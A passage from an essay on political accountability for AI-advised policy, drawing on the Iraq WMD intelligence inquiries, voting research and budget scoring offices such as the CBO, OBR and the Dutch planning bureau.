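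Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The CIA thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence thought a small Iraqi drone was mainly for reconnaissance, while the other agencies thought it was probably for spreading biological agents. The dissenters were right on all three points. A senator who did not understand centrifuges could still see that the government's nuclear experts disagreed with the CIA about the tubes, but only if she read the estimate.

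### How the doubts dropped out

Three days after finishing the secret estimate, the agencies published a white paper on the same subject. The Senate committee later compared the two documents line by line, which required access to the secret one but little technical skill.

| Subject | Secret estimate, 1 October 2002 | Public white paper, 4 October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
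| Biological programme | "We judge" that it is active and mostly larger than before 1991 | The same claim, stated as fact |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees that they are for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists disagree |
| Drone | The Air Force thinks its main role is reconnaissance | Most analysts think it is probably for biological weapons |
| Nuclear weapon this decade | Probable, with the State Department's alternative view | Probable |

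The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whether the paper would have a named author. Other officials said they kept disagreements between agencies out of public documents to avoid giving Iraq a believable cover story. Neither explanation involves intent to deceive, but readers still got a false picture of how much the agencies knew.

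Some politicians were more certain than the agencies from the start. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on 26 August 2002, before the senators had asked for the estimate, that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Pentagon officials dissatisfied with the agencies' work on terrorism had a few staff search old reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. One of them advised readers to ignore the CIA's interpretation of the evidence. The staff briefed the defence secretary in August, and the deputy national security adviser and Cheney's chief of staff in September. Those briefings included a slide criticising the agencies' methods, which the staff had left out when they briefed the head of the CIA.

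In Britain the Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of intelligence chiefs and senior officials, took responsibility for the government's public dossier of 24 September 2002. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by John Chilcot, concluded that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. The committee had made the narrower judgement that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, and the body of the dossier made clear that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. Two defence intelligence specialists recorded their reservations about the dossier a few days before publication, but Chilcot found no evidence that the committee's other members knew about them.

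The dossier also claimed that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. A review led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, later concluded that the claim should not have appeared in that form. According to the review, Blair may have reinforced the impression that the intelligence was firm by describing it to the Commons as "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (PBS, 2004).

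### Legislators who voted without the full advice

Congress authorised the war on 10 and 11 October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Members could read the 92-page intelligence estimate under secure conditions. In 2004 *The Washington Post* reported, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. Senator Bob Graham, who had asked for the estimate, read it and voted against the war, while Senator Hillary Clinton relied on briefings and voted for it.

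British MPs had the dossier, but most could not see the assessments behind it. They approved the invasion on 18 March 2003 by 412 votes to 149. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, had resigned from the cabinet the day before. He told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term, though it probably still had battlefield chemical munitions. Cook had no special expertise in weapons, but he was much closer to the truth than the government.

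UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Chilcot thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have reassessed its judgements after the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported on 14 February, or at the latest after his 7 March report, which described Iraqi cooperation as improving. The committee did not do so. Neither the committee nor the officials it advised ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons, and they treated Iraq's denials as further evidence of concealment.

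### What each inquiry could examine

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that included British staff, searched for the weapons. In autumn 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological stocks in 1991. By then, governments and legislators were already investigating how the intelligence had gone wrong. The scope of each inquiry strongly influenced whom it could blame.

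| Inquiry | Reported | Could it examine leaders' use of the intelligence? | Main finding on the advice | Main finding on its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | July 2004 | Postponed to a second phase | Agencies overstated most major judgements or lacked support for them | Some leaders' statements went beyond the agencies' judgements (2008) |
| Butler Review | July 2004 | Partly, through the dossier | Some sources were unreliable | The dossier left out important warnings, but there was no deliberate distortion |
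| Silberman–Robb Commission | March 2005 | No | Agencies were wrong in almost all their judgements | None |
| Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry | July 2016 | Yes | Officials never tested a deeply held belief | Ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty |

The Senate committee had the most access to the analysts. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and read tens of thousands of pages, but the White House refused to show them the president's daily intelligence briefs. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions about weapons. It blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had active programmes, and managers who did not challenge it. In February 2004 the committee had postponed examining whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence. It published *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* in September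 2006 and its last report on leaders' statements in June 2008, more than three years after Bush's second term began. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee found that some of the administration's inaccurate statements did not come from the agencies' judgements.

Bush appointed the second American inquiry, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, and set its deadline nearly five months after the 2004 election. The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" and described Curveball as a fabricator. It also said it was "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. *The Washington Times* nevertheless reported that the commission had found no distortion by the administration,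 an error that Media Matters pointed out in *Wash. Times falsely claimed new intel report found that Bush adminstration* (2005). An inquiry could thus appear to have cleared a leader on a question it had not investigated.

Blair resisted an independent inquiry for months, and the Commons rejected opposition motions for one three times in 2003. He gave way when Bush announced an inquiry of his own. The British panel had five members, including two serving MPs, and took just over five months (Butler 2004, *The Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*). The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because its remit excluded the political decision to go to war. The panel concluded that the government had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. It also criticised the dossier for leaving out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence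 (RFE/RL 2004). But it found no deliberate distortion, and when a journalist asked Butler who was to blame, he replied that no single individual was (*What the Butler Committee Saw*). Some of the press took the report as clearing Blair and criticising the intelligence services, as in DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004).

The Independent reported that the panel also thought it had been a mistake to publish the dossier under the intelligence committee's name, because the committee's authority made readers trust it more than they should have. Similarly, if a minister announces that a superhuman AI adviser supports her policy, the public will probably give the claim far more weight than her own opinion, even if the adviser expressed reservations.

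Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's panel, had the widest remit. He could examine the decision to go to war, its legality and planning, and the occupation, but he did not rule on whether the war was legal. Gordon Brown announced the inquiry in 2009, and it took seven years, partly because of disputes over publishing Blair's notes to Bush. Chilcot found that intelligence had not been improperly included in the dossier and that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the text. However, he found Blair's foreword more certain than the intelligence, and thought the intelligence committee should have told Blair so. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War*, the inquiry found that Blair did not lie, but it went much further than earlier ones in criticising how he presented the evidence.

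The repeated finding that nobody pressured the analysts is persuasive because it rests on interviews with many of them, but subtler influence is harder to detect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had begun to affect the agencies. According to the British Academy, Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, thought Blair's staff might have "subconsciously influenced" John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee and oversaw the dossier.

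### What Iraq cost the leaders

All three leaders won re-election. Howard was the first, in October 2004, and he increased his majority. Seven months earlier, an Australian parliamentary committee had found that his government's statements were more strongly worded than most of the intelligence it received, though more measured than its allies' statements. His opponent wanted to bring the troops home by Christmas. Australia had not lost a soldier in combat in Iraq, so few voters had suffered personally from the decision.

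Bush won in November 2004, but the war probably lost him votes. The political scientists David Karol and Edward Miguel found that his support had grown less since 2000 in states with more Iraq casualties. They estimated that without about 10,000 American dead and wounded, he would have won nearly two percentage points more of the national vote. This estimate measures the effect of casualties, so it does not show that voters punished him for falsely claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Many of his supporters did not know the claim was false. In a University of Maryland survey published that October, after the Iraq Survey Group's findings, 72% of them still believed that Iraq had had such weapons or a major programme to develop them.

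Blair won in May 2005 with a majority of 66, down from 167, and Labour's share of the vote fell from 40.7% to 35.2%. Geoffrey Evans and Robert Andersen attributed lost Labour votes to voters' falling opinion of Blair. Iraq had damaged his reputation, but so had other disputes, and their effects are hard to separate. The Conservatives had also voted for the war, and Bush's opponent, John Kerry, had voted to authorise it. Voters who wanted to punish the government for Iraq therefore had to choose between two potential leaders who had accepted much the same advice. Voters would face the same difficulty if every serious candidate followed the same AI adviser.

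Voters punished Bush's party later, when the war was going badly. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2006. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that local casualties had reduced the vote for Republican Senate candidates. Bush announced defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's resignation the day after the election. In 2008 Clinton lost the Democratic presidential nomination to Barack Obama, who had opposed the war from the start and emphasised her vote for it.

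What happened to officials bore little relation to whether they had been right. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, left office two days after the Senate committee published its report, citing personal reasons, and that December Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Bush promoted Stephen Hadley to national security adviser after Hadley had accepted blame for leaving a doubtful claim about African uranium in the 2003 State of the Union address. Scarlett became head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, with Butler's explicit support. *The Washington Post* reported in 2005 that two army analysts who had wrongly linked the aluminium tubes to nuclear weapons had received performance awards in each of the previous three years.

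People who had questioned the intelligence could fare worse than the leaders who acted on it. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) pointed to evidence in the Silberman–Robb report that two CIA analysts had lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball's reliability. The BBC's chairman, its director-general and the reporter Andrew Gilligan resigned in January 2004 after the Hutton inquiry criticised Gilligan's story that the government had exaggerated the dossier. Andrew Wilkie, who quit an Australian intelligence agency in protest just before the invasion, eventually benefited politically, winning a seat in parliament in 2010.

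The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that John McLaughlin, the CIA's acting director after Tenet, argued that it would be wrong to punish individuals for a mistake that hundreds of people around the world had made. That is a fair defence of junior analysts, but if leaders can say that the agencies misled them, and the agencies can say that everyone made the same mistake, nobody answers for it. A finance minister and the developer of her AI adviser could make the same excuses.

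The Chilcot report gave the most complete account of how a British leader had used intelligence, but it came out in July 2016, nine years after Blair left office, when voters could no longer remove him. That November the Commons voted 439 to 70 against a motion asking a committee to examine whether he had misled MPs.

### Reforms, and whether they worked

In December 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence and required the agencies to use alternative analysis, in which someone tests a conclusion against other explanations. McLaughlin had already said that every estimate would go through a "devil's advocate" review. The agencies also adopted common terms for probability. "Likely" now means 55% to 80% in the American standard and 55% to 75% in the British one. Analysts separately state their confidence in a judgement, which depends largely on the quality of the evidence. Under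 these rules, analysts could have called it likely that Iraq had mobile laboratories but stated low confidence, because almost all the evidence came from one man they had never met.

Butler had asked for future chairs of the Joint Intelligence Committee to be "demonstrably beyond influence", according to the Acronym Institute. In 2013 the committee's chairman published a letter judging it "highly likely" that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. David Cameron, then prime minister, told MPs that they could not be completely certain and would have to make a judgement. They voted against military action, 285 to 272. This time MPs had been told about the uncertainty, and they also remembered Iraq. Chilcot warned that the 2002 dossier's damaged reputation might make it harder to win support for policy based on intelligence, even when the intelligence is right.

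American intelligence agencies also seem to have become more careful. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme. They published this even though it undercut the Bush administration's case against Iran. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency broadly agreed about the period before 2003, but found that some activities had continued until 2009.

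Evidence that the new methods improve accuracy is thinner. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes reported that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, each with a numerical probability, were very good and if anything too cautious. Nobody has a comparable record from before 2003, so this does not show that the reforms improved accuracy. In 2019 Mandel and two colleagues ran an experiment with 50 analysts to test a popular technique for comparing rival hypotheses. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias and some evidence that it could increase inconsistency and error.

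Leaders who receive better advice can still reject it. In June 2025 Donald Trump said his director of national intelligence was wrong to say Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites within two days.

### How far the case carries over to an AI adviser

Investigators compared the private advice with the public statements and looked for missing doubts, which was both the simplest and the most useful check on leaders in this case. MPs could do the same for the bank guarantee without understanding the forecast. If the AI adviser had put the chance of a panic at 60% and the minister told parliament that a panic was certain, the committee could ask her about it on Monday, provided it had seen the original exchange. Congress had access to the estimate in 2002 and hardly used it, so a committee might also want a staff member whose job is to read the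 advice and report discrepancies.

Investigating the advice itself would be much harder with a superhuman AI. Many of the Senate committee's staff were former intelligence analysts, so they could follow the argument from the tanker truck to the estimate of 500 tonnes of chemical agent and see where it was weak. There were experts on both sides of the dispute over the aluminum tubes. Officials might find that an AI forecast depended on one bad source, but no human expert could judge the rest of it.

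After the invasion, search teams could check whether Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons by visiting factories and interviewing scientists. A forecast of a bank panic, by contrast, becomes untestable once the minister signs a guarantee to prevent it. After the search teams found no stockpiles, Blair put more emphasis on Saddam's intention to rebuild his weapons and on the danger of leaving him in power. The Iraq Survey Group found some evidence of that intention, but nobody can test what Saddam would have done if he had stayed in power.

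The failure to find weapons also forced governments to investigate. openDemocracy argued that even if troops had found weapons, questions would have remained about claims in the dossier that omitted the normal caveats. They would have, but Bush and Blair probably would not have set up inquiries to answer them. A guarantee could quietly cost taxpayers billions without any comparable discovery, however weak the forecast behind it. A parliament that wanted to examine such decisions would therefore need to set a review date when the minister signs, choose one before the next election, and let the reviewers examine how she used the advice as well as the advice itself.

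## Can voters tell good decisions from bad by their results?

A review date before the next election would let voters learn how a decision turned out, but they would still have to draw the right conclusion from the result. After more than fifty years of research, political scientists broadly agree that voters respond to results, but disagree about how often voters are responding to results the government caused.

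### Voters and the economy

In 1971, Gerald Kramer used US House elections from 1896 to 1964 to estimate that a 10% fall in real income per person reduced the vote share of the president's party by four or five percentage points. Healy and Malhotra note in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that scores of later studies, in the United States and elsewhere, have found that economic conditions affect votes.

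These studies show that voters use results to judge governments, but not that they use them well. A government controls only part of what happens to the economy, and Healy and Malhotra cite a 1993 analysis that found no evidence that voters should use American growth figures to judge a government's competence. Voters could allow for luck by comparing their country with others. Mark Kayser and Michael Peress reported in 2012 that voters do this, but a 2021 reanalysis found little support for their finding.

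Voters also give the election year too much weight. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found in 2014 that Americans meant to judge presidents on growth over the whole term, but relied on the final year because it was easier to recall. When the researchers gave participants the figure for the whole term, the bias disappeared. This is encouraging for results that, like growth, someone can add up and publish.

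### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Healy and Malhotra chose natural disasters because governments do not cause them, so it is easier to separate the government's response from bad luck. They examined federal disaster spending and presidential votes in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

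Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Presidents therefore had little electoral reason to spend on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2010, only 3% of federal disaster spending went to preparedness, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

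Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness. Relief goes to identifiable people straight away, while everyone shares the benefits of a levee, perhaps years after the president who paid for it has left office. Voters also cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. Presidents do not hand out relief at random, however, which weakens the evidence. Healy and Malhotra cite an estimate that politics rather than need drove nearly half of federal relief payments. If presidents sent relief to places where they were already gaining support, the payments would appear to win more votes than they did.

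*Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, so Healy and Malhotra's result need not mean that people dislike preparedness. The study that Route Fifty describes concludes that people oppose preparedness because they have missing or mistaken information about its benefits, not because they haven't experienced disasters. Both findings fit with Healy and Malhotra's if people support preparedness when a survey describes it but seldom notice it when they vote.

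### The dispute over shark attacks

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels claimed that voters punish leaders for events no government could have prevented. In July 1916, four months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by more than three percentage points in the affected counties, according to Salon (2022).

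Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, matched every fatal shark attack in American history with county election results from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. Achen and Bartels's estimate for New Jersey also shrank when Fowler and Hall analysed the counties in other reasonable ways. Fowler and Hall then applied Achen and Bartels's method to places where no shark had attacked anyone. Achen and Bartels had reported a probability of about 1% that so large an effect would appear by chance, but this test showed that about 32% was a more appropriate figure, according to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*

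Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general sway presidential elections. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) notes that the 1916 attacks also hurt New Jersey's tourist trade, so some voters had lost income. But an effect that would appear by chance about a third of the time is weak evidence that voters are irrational.

Voters may be rational even if events outside a government's control affect how they vote. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that such events can change votes by changing what voters can learn about the government. A foreign banking crash, for example, is not the finance minister's fault, but it would reveal whether she had made her country's banks hold enough capital.

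### Knowing whom to hold responsible

Voters also need to know who made a decision. In 1993 G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared 102 elections in 19 industrial democracies and rated how easily voters could tell who was responsible for policy. Responsibility was clear when a single disciplined party governed with a majority, and unclear when coalition partners, a second chamber or opposition-led committees shared power. The economy had a much stronger effect on the government's share of the vote where responsibility was clear.

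An AI adviser could make responsibility less clear by giving the minister something else to blame. *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, by Bertelli and Van Ryzin, found that Americans were less willing to vote for a politician after a bad result they could evaluate, but that the drop was smaller when they could identify the administrator behind the programme. A well-known AI adviser might reduce a minister's loss of support in the same way.

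Giving voters more information might not help. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated Metaketa I, a set of field experiments, and published the combined results in 2019. Research teams in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda gave randomly chosen voters information about politicians before an election, such as how a mayor had spent public money. The teams agreed on the combined analysis before seeing any results, so they could not select the most striking ones. On average, neither good news nor bad news had a detectable effect on how people voted.

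An earlier study in Brazil, by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, found a larger effect. In 2003 the federal government began using a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Ferraz and Finan compared places whose audits were published before the 2004 election with places whose audits were published afterwards. Among mayors with two recorded violations, publication before the election cut the chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, and by more where there was a local radio station. The effect may have been larger than in the Metaketa studies partly because radio can report an official audit to a whole town at once, whereas most Metaketa teams informed voters individually or in small groups. An AI adviser's record would probably need similar publicity to influence elections.

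### Leaders who choose what looks right

Leaders also adjust their decisions to what they expect voters to learn. In 2001 Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled a leader who knows more than voters about which of two policies will work. They defined pandering as choosing the popular policy when the leader's information favours the other.

Suppose voters think there is a 70% chance that refusing to guarantee the bank's deposits is right. Half of all ministers are able and always know the right choice. The others are ordinary, and their information is right 80% of the time. If an ordinary minister's information favours the guarantee, the guarantee has a 63% chance of being right, after allowing for the initial 70% chance that refusing is right.

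If voters never learn which choice was right, they can judge her only by what she chose. Able ministers refuse 70% of the time, and ordinary ministers who follow their information refuse 62% of the time. A refusal therefore raises voters' estimate of the chance that she is able from 50% to 53%, and a guarantee lowers it to 44%. If they think her opponent has a 50% chance of being able, she wins by refusing and loses by guaranteeing.

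If voters do learn which choice was right, a correct choice raises their belief that she is not ordinary to 56%, and a wrong one proves that she is ordinary. She then has a 63% chance of winning if she gives the guarantee and a 37% chance if she refuses. Across both cases, following her information helps her only if voters have at least about a 79% chance of learning the answer before the election.

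In this example, voters expect ministers to act honestly. In the full model, they anticipate pandering, so it is less rewarding but still occurs. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that leaders pander when the race is close and voters are unlikely to learn the policy's results before they vote. A leader who is far ahead or far behind has less reason to pander.

A better adviser only partly reduces the temptation. If an AI adviser made the ordinary minister's information right 90% of the time, following it would still help her only if voters had at least about a 63% chance of learning the answer. After a guarantee that prevents a panic, voters have almost no chance of learning it.

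Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's 2014 article on voter competence shows why better-informed voters do not always solve this problem. Information can help voters select better leaders while weakening leaders' reason to work hard. Suppose voters judge a minister's ability by her results, so she works hard to look able. If voters learned from an official report exactly how able she was, they would choose better ministers, but her results would no longer change their minds and she would have less reason to work hard.

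### Blame when a decision followed AI advice

Voters might also blame the AI adviser for a failure and excuse the minister. Experiments have found evidence both for and against this, partly because they compare different things.

Some studies suggest that officials would still be blamed when they use AI. In Ozer and colleagues' study of a judge who freed a drunk driver, participants also blamed the algorithm, but did not blame the judge any less. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants did not hold public bodies less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. They held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. A finance ministry that bought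 its AI adviser might therefore receive less blame than if it had built one, though it also chose the supplier.

Other experiments suggest that AI does protect officials from blame. In a study of 1,098 Chinese citizens, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that participants blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. Political culture might explain the difference from the Dutch result, but so might the kind of error, since many people see discrimination as worse than an administrative mistake.

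A minister without an AI adviser would still have human ones, so the more relevant comparison is between the two. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* tested biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, but the reduction was about the same when a human adviser had. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one when someone followed selfish advice. The gap was about two points on the scale, and participants punished followers of human advice no less than followers of AI advice. On this evidence, a minister would gain little political protection by replacing a human adviser with an AI system.

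She might even attract more blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which about 1,800 people imagined a bank-lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. Nobody could tell which member had caused it. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy and only works within limits that people set. They did not preregister the experiments, and their scenarios involved bank employees, not politicians.

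People may blame an AI system more when it appears to make its own choices. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the AI system chose a harmful way to reach the user's goal, and the 50 participants rated its blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The minister's adviser falls between these cases, because it proposes the guarantee but she chooses it. She would probably keep more of the blame if she presented the decision as hers than if she said the system had left her no choice.

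None of these experiments had participants vote in a real election, and blame may not translate into votes, as it did not in the study of the judge. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. In all the experiments that measured blame for errors, participants knew that something had gone wrong, whereas voters judging a bank guarantee often would not.

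### What voters would see of the bank guarantee

The minister either gives the guarantee or refuses it, and a panic either was coming or was not. Voters can see only three different results from these four combinations.

| The minister's choice | If a panic was coming | If no panic was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Voters see the cost and no panic | Voters see the cost and no panic |
| Refusal | Voters see a panic | Voters see no cost and no panic |

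Voters can therefore judge a refusal by its results, but not a guarantee.

This gives the minister an incentive that has little to do with which choice is better. Suppose she has a 90% chance of re-election after a refusal with no panic, 20% after a refusal followed by a panic, and 50% after a guarantee. Giving the guarantee then improves her chances only if the adviser puts the risk of a panic above 57%. With the earlier costs of €2 billion for a guarantee and €20 billion for a panic, the guarantee was worthwhile above 10%. Between 10% and 57%, voters who judge by results would push her to refuse when a guarantee would be better. If her chance of re-election after a guarantee were 80%, the threshold would fall to about 14%. How well voters discipline her therefore depends mostly on how they treat guarantees, the choice they are least able to judge.

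The depositors would see a clear benefit because they would get their money back, much as farmers receive disaster payments. Whether they would outvote the taxpayers depends partly on how many customers the bank has.

Voters can also misjudge the cost. The American government's Troubled Asset Relief Program, set up in 2008, invested about $245 billion in banks and eventually got back about $275 billion. In October 2010, when the government already expected a profit, a Bloomberg poll found that likely voters believed by two to one that the government would not recover the money it had lent to the banks.

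Voters may not blame the minister for the bank's failure itself. *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control* surveyed 1,652 Swiss citizens about crises that private firms had caused and public institutions had failed to prevent. Their responses depended partly on how much control they thought the institutions had. A minister might therefore persuade voters by saying that no regulator could have foreseen the failure. Voters could check that claim against the AI adviser's earlier forecasts if anyone published them.

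### Which decisions voters can judge by results

Results are most useful to voters if they arrive before the next election and voters can trace them to the decision. If a later government cannot reverse the decision, voters can punish a mistake but not correct it.

| Decision | Results before the next election? | Can voters trace them to the decision? | Can a later government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
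| Changing how an office handles passport applications | Usually, within months | Yes, applicants notice the wait | Yes |
| Cutting fuel tax | Yes | Partly, because oil prices also change | Yes |
| Refusing to guarantee a bank's deposits | Yes, if a panic follows | Mostly | Only partly, once customers have withdrawn their money |
| Guaranteeing the deposits | The cost, perhaps, but never the benefit | Not the benefit | Hardly, because the state has given its word |
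| Building flood defences | Only if there is a flood | Rarely | The money is already spent |
| Raising the pension age for people now in their forties | No | Eventually | Yes, until they are close to retiring |
| Going to war | Often | Yes, though not what would have happened otherwise | No |

Delay alone keeps voters from judging many decisions by their results. If a government spreads its decisions evenly over a four-year term and each takes a year to show results, voters can judge three-quarters of them at the next election. If each takes three years, voters can judge only a quarter.

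Voters can judge decisions about passport processing well by their results. Officials can also easily test an AI adviser on such decisions, so voters' judgement adds least where it is most reliable. To judge flood defences or bank guarantees by their results, voters would need an estimate of the damage avoided, and they would have to believe it. Voters could easily trace the war in Iraq to the leaders who chose it, but removing those leaders could not undo the war.

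How a government carries out a decision also affects how easily voters can judge it. A government that follows AI advice on flood defences could build them first in towns chosen by lottery. After a flood, voters could compare the protected towns with the others and see roughly what would have happened without the defences. Officials would need a good explanation for the towns that lost the lottery.

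### A study that could settle more of the question

A survey experiment could fill one gap in the research at low cost. Participants would read about a minister who followed or overruled advice from an AI system or a human expert. One group would see only what voters would see, such as the cost of a guarantee and the absence of a panic. The other group would also read an official estimate of the damage avoided. Comparing the groups would show whether the estimate leads people to judge the minister more fairly, but not whether they would remember it when they vote.

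That would take a field study, and local government is the most promising place for one because many mayors make similar decisions. A national government could offer an AI adviser on road repairs or school admissions to towns chosen by lottery, and agree in advance how to measure good results. A second lottery would decide whether each town's results came out before or after the election, as in the Brazilian audits. Researchers would then check whether publishing poor results reduced the vote as much for mayors who followed the AI adviser as for mayors who relied on their own staff.

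The study would have to be large. If 40% of mayors normally won re-election and publishing poor results cut this to 33%, researchers would need about 740 mayors with poor results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing mayors with and without the AI adviser would take several times as many. Brazil, with more than 5,500 municipalities, might be large enough. In most other countries, researchers would have to combine several elections.

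## Can independent scoring bodies check AI policy advice?

Few of the finance minister's opponents would believe her estimate of the damage her guarantee had prevented. Many countries leave such estimates to a scoring body, an independent public office that publishes forecasts of a policy's cost and effects. Examples include the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and the Dutch planning bureau. These forecasts are often far off, yet legislators who could not produce one use them to question leaders who have an incentive to be optimistic. A similar office could keep an AI adviser's record.

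### How the CBO scores a bill

Congress created the CBO in 1974 so that it would not have to depend on the president's figures. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes a procedure with four main steps:

1. **Baseline.** The CBO projects spending, revenue and debt for the next ten years, assuming that current laws generally stay as they are. Budget law sets many of the rules for doing this.
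2. **Estimate.** When a committee approves a bill, analysts estimate how far it would move spending and revenue away from the baseline. They allow for people's reactions, such as farmers planting different crops under a new farm policy. Staff of a separate congressional committee estimate most tax changes.
3. **Publication.** The CBO sends the estimate to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees, and posts it online at about the same time. It publishes roughly 1,000 a year and never recommends a policy.
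4. **Comparison.** After each financial year, the CBO compares its projections with what the government actually raised and spent.

The last step works much better for the whole budget than for a single law. Doug Elmendorf, then the CBO's director, explained why in a 2013 blog post, *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections*. Most bills the CBO scores never become law. When one does, its effects are usually mixed into a larger account, and nobody can know what the government would have spent without it.

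The form of a forecast also affects how well anyone can score it. Cost estimates give a single figure, as the CBO (2025) noted, so the outcome shows the size of the error but not how sure the analysts were. Some of the CBO's economic forecasts are ranges instead. In February, the CBO (2026) estimated a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 would be between 3.9% and 5.4%. If it published 30 such ranges, about 20 should contain the outcome. If only ten did, the CBO would be overconfident.

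### The British and Dutch versions

The OBR, which had 55 staff in March 2026, publishes five-year forecasts twice a year. Government departments estimate what each tax or welfare measure will cost, and the OBR scrutinises their figures. The law forbids it to consider the effects of alternative policies, so it cannot score opposition proposals or options a minister rejected.

Since 1986 the Dutch bureau has costed the election programmes of parties that volunteer them, including opposition parties. Each party submits a detailed list of measures, and the bureau estimates their effects on matters such as the deficit, jobs and household incomes, using the same baseline and methods for every party. Parties see provisional results and can change their measures before the bureau publishes all the results together.

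Voters can therefore compare parties before an election instead of waiting to see the effects of their policies. But parties can adjust their programmes to do well in the bureau's models, and some refuse to take part. The Party for Freedom came first in the 2023 election without submitting its programme. The Dutch system shows that one office can examine options that never become policy. A committee reviewing an AI adviser's advice would need this if it wanted to see the forecast for refusing a guarantee as well as for granting one.

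### How accurate the scoring bodies are

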